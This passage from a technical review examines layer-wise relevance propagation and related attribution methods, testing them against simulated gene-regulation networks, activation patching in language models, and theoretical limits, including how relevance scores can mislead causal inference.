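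The second part, STATE, receives 64 control cells encoded by scGPT and a label for the perturbation. It mixes information between the cells and predicts a set of perturbed cells. Because no control cell is paired with a perturbed cell, training compares the whole predicted set with a set of real perturbed cells.

The trained model distinguishes perturbations well but is less accurate at predicting exact expression levels. Its average prediction for a perturbation is closer to the correct observed average than to 96.2% of the observed averages for other perturbations. On the 20 genes that change most, the predicted and observed changes have a correlation of 0.704. Across all genes, the model's root mean squared error is 0.855, which is worse than the 0.606 obtained by always predicting the average perturbed cell. On the 20 genes that change most, the model's error is lower than that of this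 constant prediction, at 1.123 against 1.256.

A poor match between the scores and the graph could mean that the model didn't learn the regulation or that LRP doesn't reveal what the model learned.

### Two scores for each gene

For each perturbation, both scores have to come down to one number per output gene before anyone can compare them with d and t.

**Perturbation relevance** is the share of a gene's predicted expression that LRP assigns to the perturbation label. Averaging this share over cells gives one number for each of the 128 output genes.

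**Gene relevance** follows the other route, back through scGPT to the expression levels in the control cell. This gives a table of 128 input genes by 128 output genes for every perturbation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep only the entries for the perturbed input gene, which again leaves 128 numbers. If gene 1 is perturbed, the number for gene 2 is the contribution of gene 1's normal expression to gene 2's predicted expression.

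Both scores divide up the predicted level, whereas d and t describe changes. Letzgus and colleagues' argument about reference values implies that the reference for explaining a change should be the control level rather than zero.

### Arrows, signs and total effects

Average precision measures whether a score ranks the direct targets first. Sign agreement measures how often the score has the same sign as the direct effect. Spearman correlation measures how closely the ranking by score matches the ranking by total effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues calculate each measure for every perturbation and then average over all 128.

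Differential expression computed from the simulated data did much better than any score from the model on all three measures. The paper treats it as an upper bound on what the model could have learned from the data. Perturbation relevance did about as well as differential expression computed from the model's own predictions, and slightly better on total effects.

This near tie makes sense, because only the perturbation label tells the model whether gene 1 or gene 2 was perturbed. A gene's predicted response has to come through that label, so the label's relevance should resemble the predicted response. Removing the label and recording how the predictions changed also gave similar results on all three measures. LRP therefore added little to recovering the graph beyond what a user could learn by running the model with and without the perturbation.

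Gene relevance recovered direct arrows modestly better than chance (p = 0.001), but it did not recover the signs or the total effects. Masking the gene in the input, the corresponding test without LRP, was even closer to chance on direct arrows and also did poorly on signs and total effects.

The researchers developed their analysis on the first context and looked at the second only after finalizing the procedure. The results were similar, which makes it unlikely that they had tuned the procedure to one network. The model had trained on both contexts, though, so the comparison doesn't test whether the model can handle a new one.

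The signs of scores from models of real cells are similarly unreliable. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares the models' internal circuits with a screen that used CRISPR interference to lower the expression of one gene at a time. The signs agreed in 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and the Spearman correlation between the sizes of the effects was only 0.038. Of 599 source genes, 36 (6%) had predicted targets that responded more often than expected at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

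### Why gene relevance may miss the signs

Gene relevance might fail the sign test even if the model had learned every arrow correctly. In the chain, gene 1 raises gene 2, so a faithful score for gene 1's normal expression would be positive. Because d includes the direction of the push, the direct effect is positive for an upward push but negative for a downward one. The simulator chooses the direction at random, so unless the researchers reversed the scores for downward pushes, which they don't mention, a score that reproduced A exactly would match the sign of the direct effect only about half the time. Its correlations with the total effects would also tend to cancel out when averaged.

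A more basic problem is that a network could also make excellent predictions by copying each control cell and adding the right shift for the perturbation. In a linear system like this one, a constant push changes each gene's average level but not how much the genes vary or how they vary together. Apart from measurement noise and rescaling, the perturbed cells therefore look like control cells with t added.

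In that network, gene 1's expression in the control cell has no influence on the prediction for gene 2. Gene relevance would correctly be zero for every arrow, because the network doesn't use those inputs. All the regulatory information would be in a table of 128 shifts per context, which the network looks up by perturbation label. The weak recovery in the actual experiment may come from correlations between genes that scGPT learned while filling in hidden values.

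The cell-type experiments in the same paper avoid this difficulty. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use LRP to explain how simple classifiers built on pretrained models recognise types of blood and brain cells, then check whether the scores favour established marker genes. The scores pick out these genes far better than a ranking by expression level does. But a marker gene only has to help tell cell types apart, which is what a classifier needs. A model can predict the effect of a perturbation without representing the causal links that transmit it.

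### What rewired networks control for

The p-value of 0.001 comes from comparing the true graph with 999 rewired versions of it. To rewire a graph, a program repeatedly picks two arrows at random and exchanges their targets, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. After many exchanges few of the original arrows remain, but every gene keeps its degree, the number of arrows entering and leaving it. The researchers keep the scores the same and recalculate the average precision for each rewired graph. None of the 999 matched the true graph's average precision, which gives the lowest p-value possible with that number of graphs. This is strong evidence that the recovery isn't due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how large the recovery is.

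Preserving the degrees matters because a few genes in most biological databases have very many connections. Predicting that such a gene connects to everything will often be right without revealing anything specific about it. In *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) calculated how often each pair of nodes was connected across rewired versions of a network. This frequency depends only on the degrees, yet it separated real from absent edges with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in 17 of 20 biomedical networks.

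Predictions based on degree don't carry over well between networks built in different ways. When Zietz and colleagues used degrees from a network compiled from the literature to predict connections in a network from systematic experiments, the AUROC fell to about 0.5 for protein interactions and 0.59 for transcription factors and their targets. A gene may have many connections in the literature partly because many people have studied it.

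The same control changes how scores from real single-cell models should be interpreted. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for edges based on attention weights. Degree structure alone gives 0.69, nearly three quarters of the way from chance (0.5) to the observed result.

Besides degrees, a gene's tendency to respond to many different perturbations can let a score do well without capturing specific relationships between genes. In the same study, attention weights predicted which genes would respond to a knockdown with an AUROC of 0.704, while each gene's variance alone, without a model, gave 0.881.

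In the 128-gene simulator, degrees offer little help. Every gene has exactly ten regulators, so the number of arrows into a gene can't help to rank the targets of a perturbation. The rewired graphs are therefore not much harder to beat than ordinary random ones when the test covers the whole network. They matter more in a test that assumes the analyst knows only a small part of the network.

### When only a few arrows are known

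For each perturbation, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues selected the six genes with the largest differential expression in the training data, excluding the perturbed gene. They assumed the analyst knows which of those six are direct targets, but not the signs or strengths of the effects, and knows nothing about the remaining genes. Average precision requires knowing which genes are not targets, so they used recall@20, the fraction of the known direct targets that rank among a score's top 20 genes.

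They compared the results with three controls. One replaced the known targets with randomly chosen genes, and another matched the scores for one perturbation with the known targets of a different perturbation. All the scores clearly beat both of these controls. These two comparisons alone might well suggest that the model had learned direct regulation.

In the third control, none of the scores did significantly better on the true graph than on the rewired graphs. The researchers conclude that the scores rank the strongly responding genes near the top but do not distinguish the direct targets among them.

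Suppose, for example, that a score places all six selected genes in its top 20, and four of them are direct targets. Recall is then 4 out of 4. If only one of the six is a direct target in a rewired graph, that gene is still in the top 20, so recall is 1 out of 1. A randomly chosen gene would be in the top 20 only about 16% of the time (20 out of 127). Recall is therefore much higher than for random genes but the same on the real and rewired graphs, even though the score contains no information about which of the six are direct targets.

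This explanation assumes that the six selected genes stay the same and only the arrows change. If so, the fixed selection does more than the preserved degrees to make the control demanding here.

Given this result, the earlier p-value could have arisen because gene relevance tracks only the size of the response, not its sign. Direct targets tend to respond more strongly than other genes in this simulator, so such a score would beat rewired graphs when all 127 genes are counted but lose that advantage among the six strongest responders.

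However, the test may be too small to detect a slight but real advantage. A rewired graph has only about 60 direct targets among the 768 selected genes in a context, so its recall varies a good deal by chance.

A null model should thus preserve any pattern that could produce good scores without information about the arrows, and the relevant patterns depend on the question. To test for direct regulation, one could compare direct targets with other genes that respond equally strongly. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, applies a similar idea to real cells, with one control that shuffles the regulatory labels only among gene pairs with similar co-expression and similar degree. About 27 of the study's 141 hypotheses about scGPT and a second model, Geneformer, passed their main control, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest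 combination of controls.

### Relevance as a warning of poor predictions

Relevance was more useful for judging the model's predictions than for finding arrows in the gene network. For each perturbation, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues calculated the perturbation label's share of the total absolute relevance. Across perturbations, this share had a Spearman correlation of 0.897 with prediction quality, which they measured as the correlation between predicted and observed changes.

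Some relationship is expected, because a model that makes little use of the label will predict much the same cells for every perturbation and miss what is specific to each one. But a user might notice this from the output alone, for instance because the predicted changes are unusually small, so the researchers adjusted for the size, spread and sparsity of those changes. The correlation fell to 0.666, so the relevance share still contains information that these summaries of the output lack.

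The strength of the push varies threefold between perturbations and could account for part of what remains. A stronger push is probably both easier to predict and more likely to draw relevance to the label. Adjusting for the size of the predicted change removes some of this influence, but only as far as the model predicts that size correctly. The simulator has the true strengths, so one could adjust for them directly.

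Calculating the share requires no measurements of the perturbed cells, so a laboratory could use it to decide which of a model's predictions to check first.

After five epochs of training, perturbation relevance already recovered more of the known targets than it did in untrained networks, but differential expression in the model's predictions did not. This comparison used the test with six genes per perturbation, so the improvement probably reflects the model learning which genes respond rather than which are direct targets.

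These diagnostics still need testing on perturbations and contexts that the model hasn't trained on, where users would most want a warning. *Mechanisms Matter* (Qi and Chapfuwa, 2026), whose simulator is the other basis for the one used here, found that none of the models it tested generalised between contexts with different causal mechanisms, even on synthetic data. STATE has also had mixed results on real screens. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran standard causal discovery algorithms on STATE's predictions and obtained an F1 of 0.462. This was clearly better than a sparse linear regression trained only on control cells, but missed more than half of the real edges. They attribute part of the problem to models predicting similar, widespread responses to different perturbations. A low relevance share for the perturbation label might reveal that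 failure, but the correlation of 0.897 comes from simulated perturbations that the model had already seen.

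## Whether relevance matches the effect of intervening on the network

In the simulated cells, relevance followed the model's responses but did not single out the direct arrows in the causal graph. But LRP was originally meant to describe only the network, not the world. Anyone with the network can test how well it does this by changing an input or an internal activation, rerunning the network and comparing the result with the relevance scores.

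The simplest test is leave-one-out (LOO), which removes one input and records how far the output falls:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

In a linear network, removing an input by setting it to zero lowers the output by the weight times the input, which is exactly the input's relevance. In nonlinear networks the two can differ. In the small ReLU network used to introduce LRP, u had a relevance of 10, but removing it lowered the output by only 4. Leave-one-out (LOO) needs a separate run for every input, so an approximation from one backward pass would be useful.

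### Passing relevance through attention

Attention contains operations that the original LRP rules did not cover. Each token, such as a word or one value in a series, has three vectors, called its query, key and value. The products of queries and keys give scores called logits. The softmax turns these into attention weights A, and the output O is a weighted sum of the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \qquad\qquad O = AV$$

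where d is the length of a key vector. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived propagation rules for each of these steps. Wang and colleagues used a close relative of these rules for their forecasting transformer.

When two activations are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each half of the relevance. With a baseline of zero, both have the same Shapley value, because the product is zero if either factor is missing. In the CausalFormer example, where two attention weights and their values contributed 4 and 2 to a sum with relevance 1, AttnLRP gives the first weight and its value 1/3 each, and the second weight and its value 1/6 each. These four relevances add up to 1, while CausalFormer's add up to 2.

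The softmax rule is a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual logits x, with softmax outputs s:

$$R_i^{\text{logit}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{weight}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{weight}}\Big)$$

Suppose the logits are 2 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and only the first weight has relevance, equal to 1. The first logit then receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 stays with the constant term of the expansion. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N for each input, as if it had a built-in bias, and a bias can also keep relevance.

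Some earlier variants forced the softmax to conserve relevance. A logit of zero could then receive relevance, and the next rule would divide by that zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, two such variants produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

Normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, need their own rule because an expansion at the actual input would leave over 99% of the relevance in the constant term. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a constant, an idea from *XAI for Transformers* (2022). That paper also introduced CP-LRP, a simpler way of handling attention that treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values and none passes through the softmax to the queries and keys.

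Other differences between implementations affect the scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions did not propagate relevance through the feed-forward blocks, and *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing versions for ignoring how the network encodes each token's position.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules by replacing tokens or image regions with a baseline value, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two confidence curves.

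| Model and task | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet photographs | 0.80 | 6.06 | 6.19 |

Both LRP variants used the gamma rule in the vision transformer. AttnLRP's advantage there was so small that Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax if computation is a concern.

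### Two networks that compute the same function

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule lacks this property. Its example is f = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first.

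| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| AttnLRP, all three multiplied in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The factor multiplied last gets half of the relevance, and the other two share the rest. The third row is not in You et al. and follows from AttnLRP's general rule for a product of N factors. Regrouping the multiplication doesn't affect LOO, because removing any factor makes the output zero. But LOO's scores add up to 72, so a method that conserves the output of 24 can't reproduce them.

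You et al. cite earlier work that found similar violations in networks with ReLU and batch-normalization layers. In a ReLU network, the basic rule avoids these violations if the denominators include the biases, because it then equals gradient × input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

To see how much the grouping matters in a trained network, they used linear attention, which omits the softmax, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are the same product. They built two networks with identical weights that differed only in this grouping, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Both networks reached 85% accuracy and give the same output for every image, but AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79.

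Their correlations with LOO were 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients is implementation invariant and gave identical scores for both, but its correlation with LOO was −0.37, so invariance alone doesn't make scores match the effect of removing a pixel. These low correlations may partly be due to how You et al. process the scores. They divide each set by its sum before correlating them, which reverses every sign if the sum is negative.

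A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The proof therefore establishes a defect in the rule, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that defect distorts an ordinary transformer's scores.

### Skipping the softmax

You et al. then tested ordinary attention in BERT, a 12-layer language model, using versions trained to classify the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). They calculated LOO by masking one token at a time. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two removal curves, as in the tests by Achtibat et al.

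| Data | Method | Correlation with LOO | Gap between removal curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST | Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SST | LOO itself | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | LOO itself | 1 | 3.14 |

Passing no relevance through the softmax more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out (LOO) on single sentences but makes almost no difference on full reviews. You et al. suggest that this is because longer texts contain more correlated words.

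The layer-by-layer results are similarly mixed. On SST, skipping the softmax only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, while skipping it only in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation to 0.29. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. But on IMDB, skipping it in just the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

LOO's results in the last column complicate its use as the standard. On full reviews, the gap for LOO is less than half the gap for either LRP variant. A long review usually expresses the same opinion several times, so masking one word changes little, and LOO doesn't reliably show which words matter when many are removed together. A low correlation with LOO therefore doesn't mean that a score fails every test based on intervention.

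Neither treatment of the softmax is right in general, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens equal logits, so each has a weight of 0.5. Their values are 3 and 1, so the output is 2. Masking either token sends all the attention to the other.

| Score | Token with value 3 | Token with value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −1 |
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| AttnLRP, both logits 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
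| AttnLRP, both logits 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, both logits 8 | 1.75 | −0.75 |

The second token lowers the output by taking attention from the first. CP-LRP misses this because it treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP can detect it, but the size of its correction depends on the level the logits share, which has no effect on the output. (The AttnLRP rows sum to 1 because the softmax's constant term absorbs the rest.)

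You et al. propose treating a whole attention block as one unit when propagating relevance, so that the result would no longer depend on how the block groups its products. They have not yet developed a rule that does this.

### Replacing activations inside a language model

LOO changes only the inputs, so it can't test claims about the internal computation graph. The standard method for that is activation patching:

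1. Run the model on an original prompt and on a patch prompt that differs in the detail of interest.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one from the patch prompt.
3. Record how much the output changes.

Every component needs its own run, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching approximates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If n is a component's activation on the original prompt, n′ its activation on the patch prompt and L the output measure, the estimated effect is

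$$\hat{c}_{\text{gradient}} = (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. (Rezaei Jafari also led the study of simulated cells.) LRP's score for a component can be written as its activation times a coefficient ρ, which collects everything the rules did on the way down from the output. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps ρ but multiplies it by the change in activation:

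$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}} = (n' - n)\cdot\rho$$

The patch prompt thus does the job of a reference value in regression.

RelP uses the basic rule for linear layers, where ρ is the ordinary gradient, so the improvement must come from the other layers. For an activation function, RelP uses the output divided by the input, and in normalization layers it holds the divisor constant. GPT-2's activation function, the GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), shows the effect of the first change. If a neuron's input goes from −1.5 to 1, its output rises by 0.94. The gradient at −1.5 is slightly negative and predicts a fall of 0.32. The ratio predicts a rise of 0.17, which is much too small but in the right direction.

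Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both approximations with real patching on sentences such as "Then, Tom and Ann went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should answer "Ann". The patch prompt swaps the two names, and the output measure is the difference between the two answers' logits. The table gives correlations with real patching over 100 pairs of prompts. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. MLP refers to the feed-forward blocks.

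| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention outputs: gradient | Attention outputs: RelP | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
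| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The RelP results are the best evidence so far that relevance can describe a network's internal workings. RelP matches the effect of interventions better than the gradient does in every comparison except GPT-2 small's attention outputs, and its advantage is usually largest for the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

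The agreement is weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. RelP's correlation for the residual stream also falls with model size within each of the three families tested at several sizes. This is unfortunate because people most need an approximation for large models. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1.

These results are not evidence for AttnLRP's handling of the softmax, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, neither AttnLRP's nor CP-LRP's. They suggest that better rules for attention might improve the results. They did use the halving rule for products in the gated layers of Qwen2 and Gemma.

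They also used RelP to find circuits, small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. The task was matching verbs to subjects, as in choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. To check a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured

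$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(\text{circuit}) - L(\text{nothing})}{L(\text{full model}) - L(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps per example. Relevance only selected the candidates here. The evidence that a circuit works comes from the replacement test on 100 held-out examples.

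### Rules that lose track of later layers

If relevance describes how a network reached its output, it should depend on the last layers, which produce that output. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that under some widely used rules, relevance is largely independent of those layers.

Their theorem concerns the α1β0 rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose outputs all lie along one line. The pattern of relevance at the bottom of the network is therefore nearly the same whatever relevance enters at the top, except for its overall size or sign.

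For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron on its own side in the previous layer and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first output, the split is 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.5002 and 0.4998 after five. Starting at the second output swaps these shares, so after five layers the explanations of the two outputs are nearly identical. Shares of 1.6 and −0.6 would also conserve relevance, but the difference between the two sides would more than double at every layer. Negative relevance can therefore preserve information from later layers, but it can also amplify noise.

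Sixt and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 photographs each, and on a smaller network. With α1β0, the heatmaps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph were almost indistinguishable. The heatmaps also hardly changed when the researchers replaced the weights of the last layers with random numbers, even though this destroys the classifier. In another test, two random sets of relevance scores at the top of the network became nearly parallel as they were propagated back toward the input.

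The result does not apply equally to all versions of LRP:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| α1β0 | The theorem applies |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, including its squared-weights rule | The theorem applies |
| α2β1 | Converged in experiments |
| α5β4 | Converged considerably in ResNet-50, less in VGG-16 |
| Basic rule in the dense layers, α1β0 or α2β1 in the convolutional layers | Partly repaired in VGG-16, not in ResNet-50 |
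| Basic rule throughout a ReLU network | Exempt, because it equals gradient × input |

The theorem does not cover the gamma rule with a finite γ, which can pass on negative shares, but the rule approaches α1β0 as γ grows. It also does not apply to CausalFormer or the forecasting transformer, which keep negative contributions while propagating relevance. The theorem is more relevant to the network that predicts age from faces, where Letzgus and colleagues used α1β0 in the convolutional layers. Their heatmaps did change with the reference value, so information from the restructured top layers reached the heatmaps. However, Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 with mixed rules, the upper layers could rescale regions of the heatmap but not change the details within them.

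One response is to mix propagation rules, as Samek and colleagues recommend. Another is to subtract the explanation of all other classes from that of the chosen class, which makes heatmaps more specific. Sixt and colleagues reply that the subtraction does not remove the convergence.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such maps differently, arguing that they represent the input information used in a decision and were misread as scores of the inputs. This may justify using the heatmap as a picture, but a causal graph needs a score for each input that is specific to one output, and under this interpretation the maps don't provide one.

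### What scores that add up cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model from attribution scores alone. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

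An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, it gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. By the theorem, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method can guarantee better results than guessing if the class of possible models is rich enough. "Rich enough" roughly means that the class contains piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood in question.

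A function of one input is enough to see why. For positive x, compare f(x) = x with

$$h(x) = 3x - 4\max(0,\; x - 0.5)$$

The functions f and h both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of zero, every complete method therefore gives x a score of 1 under both functions, even though f is rising at x = 1 and h is falling. The proof generalizes this by constructing a model for any combination of score and local behaviour. So a positive score doesn't imply that raising the input raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

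Whether this applies to LRP depends on how the rule treats biases. In a ReLU network for h, the basic rule with biases in the denominators gives x a score of −1 and leaves 2 with the bias. The score isn't complete, but its sign is right. Leaving the biases out of the denominators conserves relevance among the inputs, but x then receives the full 1, which has the wrong sign and loses the information about the slope.

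The theorem treats an attribution as a function of the model's input-output behaviour. It therefore does not cover LRP variants that can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function, but this does not make those variants reliable. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove always succeeds for sufficiently small changes to the input. The same is true of gradient × input wherever the input is not zero, because dividing by the input recovers the gradient.

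The theorem does cover the Shapley values that Letzgus and colleagues used as their standard for regression. LRP's agreement with those values is good evidence that it divides a price sensibly relative to a reference, but not that it predicts how a slightly higher bid would change the price.

A guarantee that covers every possible model may be stricter than necessary, since training may rarely produce the models that violate it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output, and which inputs the model was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. LRP was not one of the five methods tested.

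A later paper, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), argues that the problem also arises in very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says such failures occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for, which is a fair defence of the methods but doesn't help someone who needs the answer.

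Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of an input, and a user wants to detect a change larger than ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen test values, the probability of detecting it is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for 92%. The cost rises steeply when inputs can act together. For ten inputs, the same level of certainty takes about 20,000 queries.

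### What an intervention can confirm

The scores for x₁x₂x₃ added up to 24 with either grouping, so conservation couldn't show which division was right. Intervening instead means changing the value of one part of the network and observing what the network does.

This matters most when one input can substitute for another. Suppose both bidders in the auction network offer 1,000. The price is the higher bid, and LRP gives each bidder a relevance of 500. A second network that sets the price at the average of the two bids produces the same price and relevance scores. But an intervention that removes one bidder, setting that bid to zero, leaves the price at 1,000 in the first network and lowers it to 500 in the second.

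Removing bidders only one at a time would also mislead, because each bidder in the first network would seem not to matter, although removing both shows that they do. Networks with backups therefore require interventions on groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of the network.

The result also depends on what replaces the original value. Masking a word or blacking out a pixel can create an input unlike anything in the training data, so the network's reaction may not reflect its normal behaviour. Activation patching reduces this problem by using activations from a real prompt, although combining activations from two prompts can still produce an unusual state.

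Relevance can narrow down which neurons to test by intervention. Achtibat and colleagues did this with Phi-1.5, a small language model that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP pointed to a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. They switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets, and the model then placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The two changes together altered the output, but amplifying the second neuron alone might have been enough. Switching off only the first neuron, and comparing the result with switching off neurons of low relevance, would test whether the answer "Arctic" depends on the neuron AttnLRP pointed to.

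## Inputs that earn relevance without being causes

Changing an input and rerunning a network can confirm that the output depends on that input, but not that the input causes anything outside the network. A causal graph built from relevance scores can therefore be false even if the scores describe the network correctly and the network's predictions are perfect.

### A perfect prediction from two non-causes

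Suppose a target y equals a hidden signal z, and a network has two inputs:

- x₁ = z + h
- x₂ = h

Here h is a disturbance that is independent of z and that nobody measures directly. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the disturbance and equals y exactly. At (1.5, 0.5) the predictor outputs 1, and LRP's basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. Setting either input to zero changes the output by exactly that input's relevance, so the explanation is as faithful as possible.

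A graph based on these scores would have an arrow from each input to y, and both would be false, because changing either measurement would not change y. The input x₁ shares a cause, z, with y. The input x₂ is a suppressor variable, which means it is uncorrelated with y but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in x₁. If z and h each have a variance of 1, the best predictor based on x₁ alone is 0.5x₁, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding x₂ lowers the error to zero.

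The table shows the effect of raising one quantity by 1.

| Quantity raised by 1 | Change in the network's output | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, at the network's input | +1 | 0 |
| x₂, at the network's input | −1 | 0 |
| The disturbance h | 0 | 0 |
| The signal z | +1 | +1 |

The network needs x₂ to make its output independent of the disturbance. Across the data, its output is therefore uncorrelated with x₂.

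*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. With the paper's numbers, a reading of 130 makes diabetes more than 99% likely after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrates, but less than 0.1% likely after one with 100 units. For a given reading, a good model therefore predicts a lower probability of diabetes after a larger breakfast, and a careless reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against the disease.

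Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the whole population but related among patients with the same glucose reading, because the more breakfast raised the reading, the less diabetes contributed to it.

### Adding time lags

Time order doesn't prevent the problem. Let z and h take fresh random values at every step, and let y follow z one step later with a little noise e:

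$$x_{1,t} = z_t + h_t \qquad x_{2,t} = h_t \qquad y_t = z_{t-1} + e_t$$

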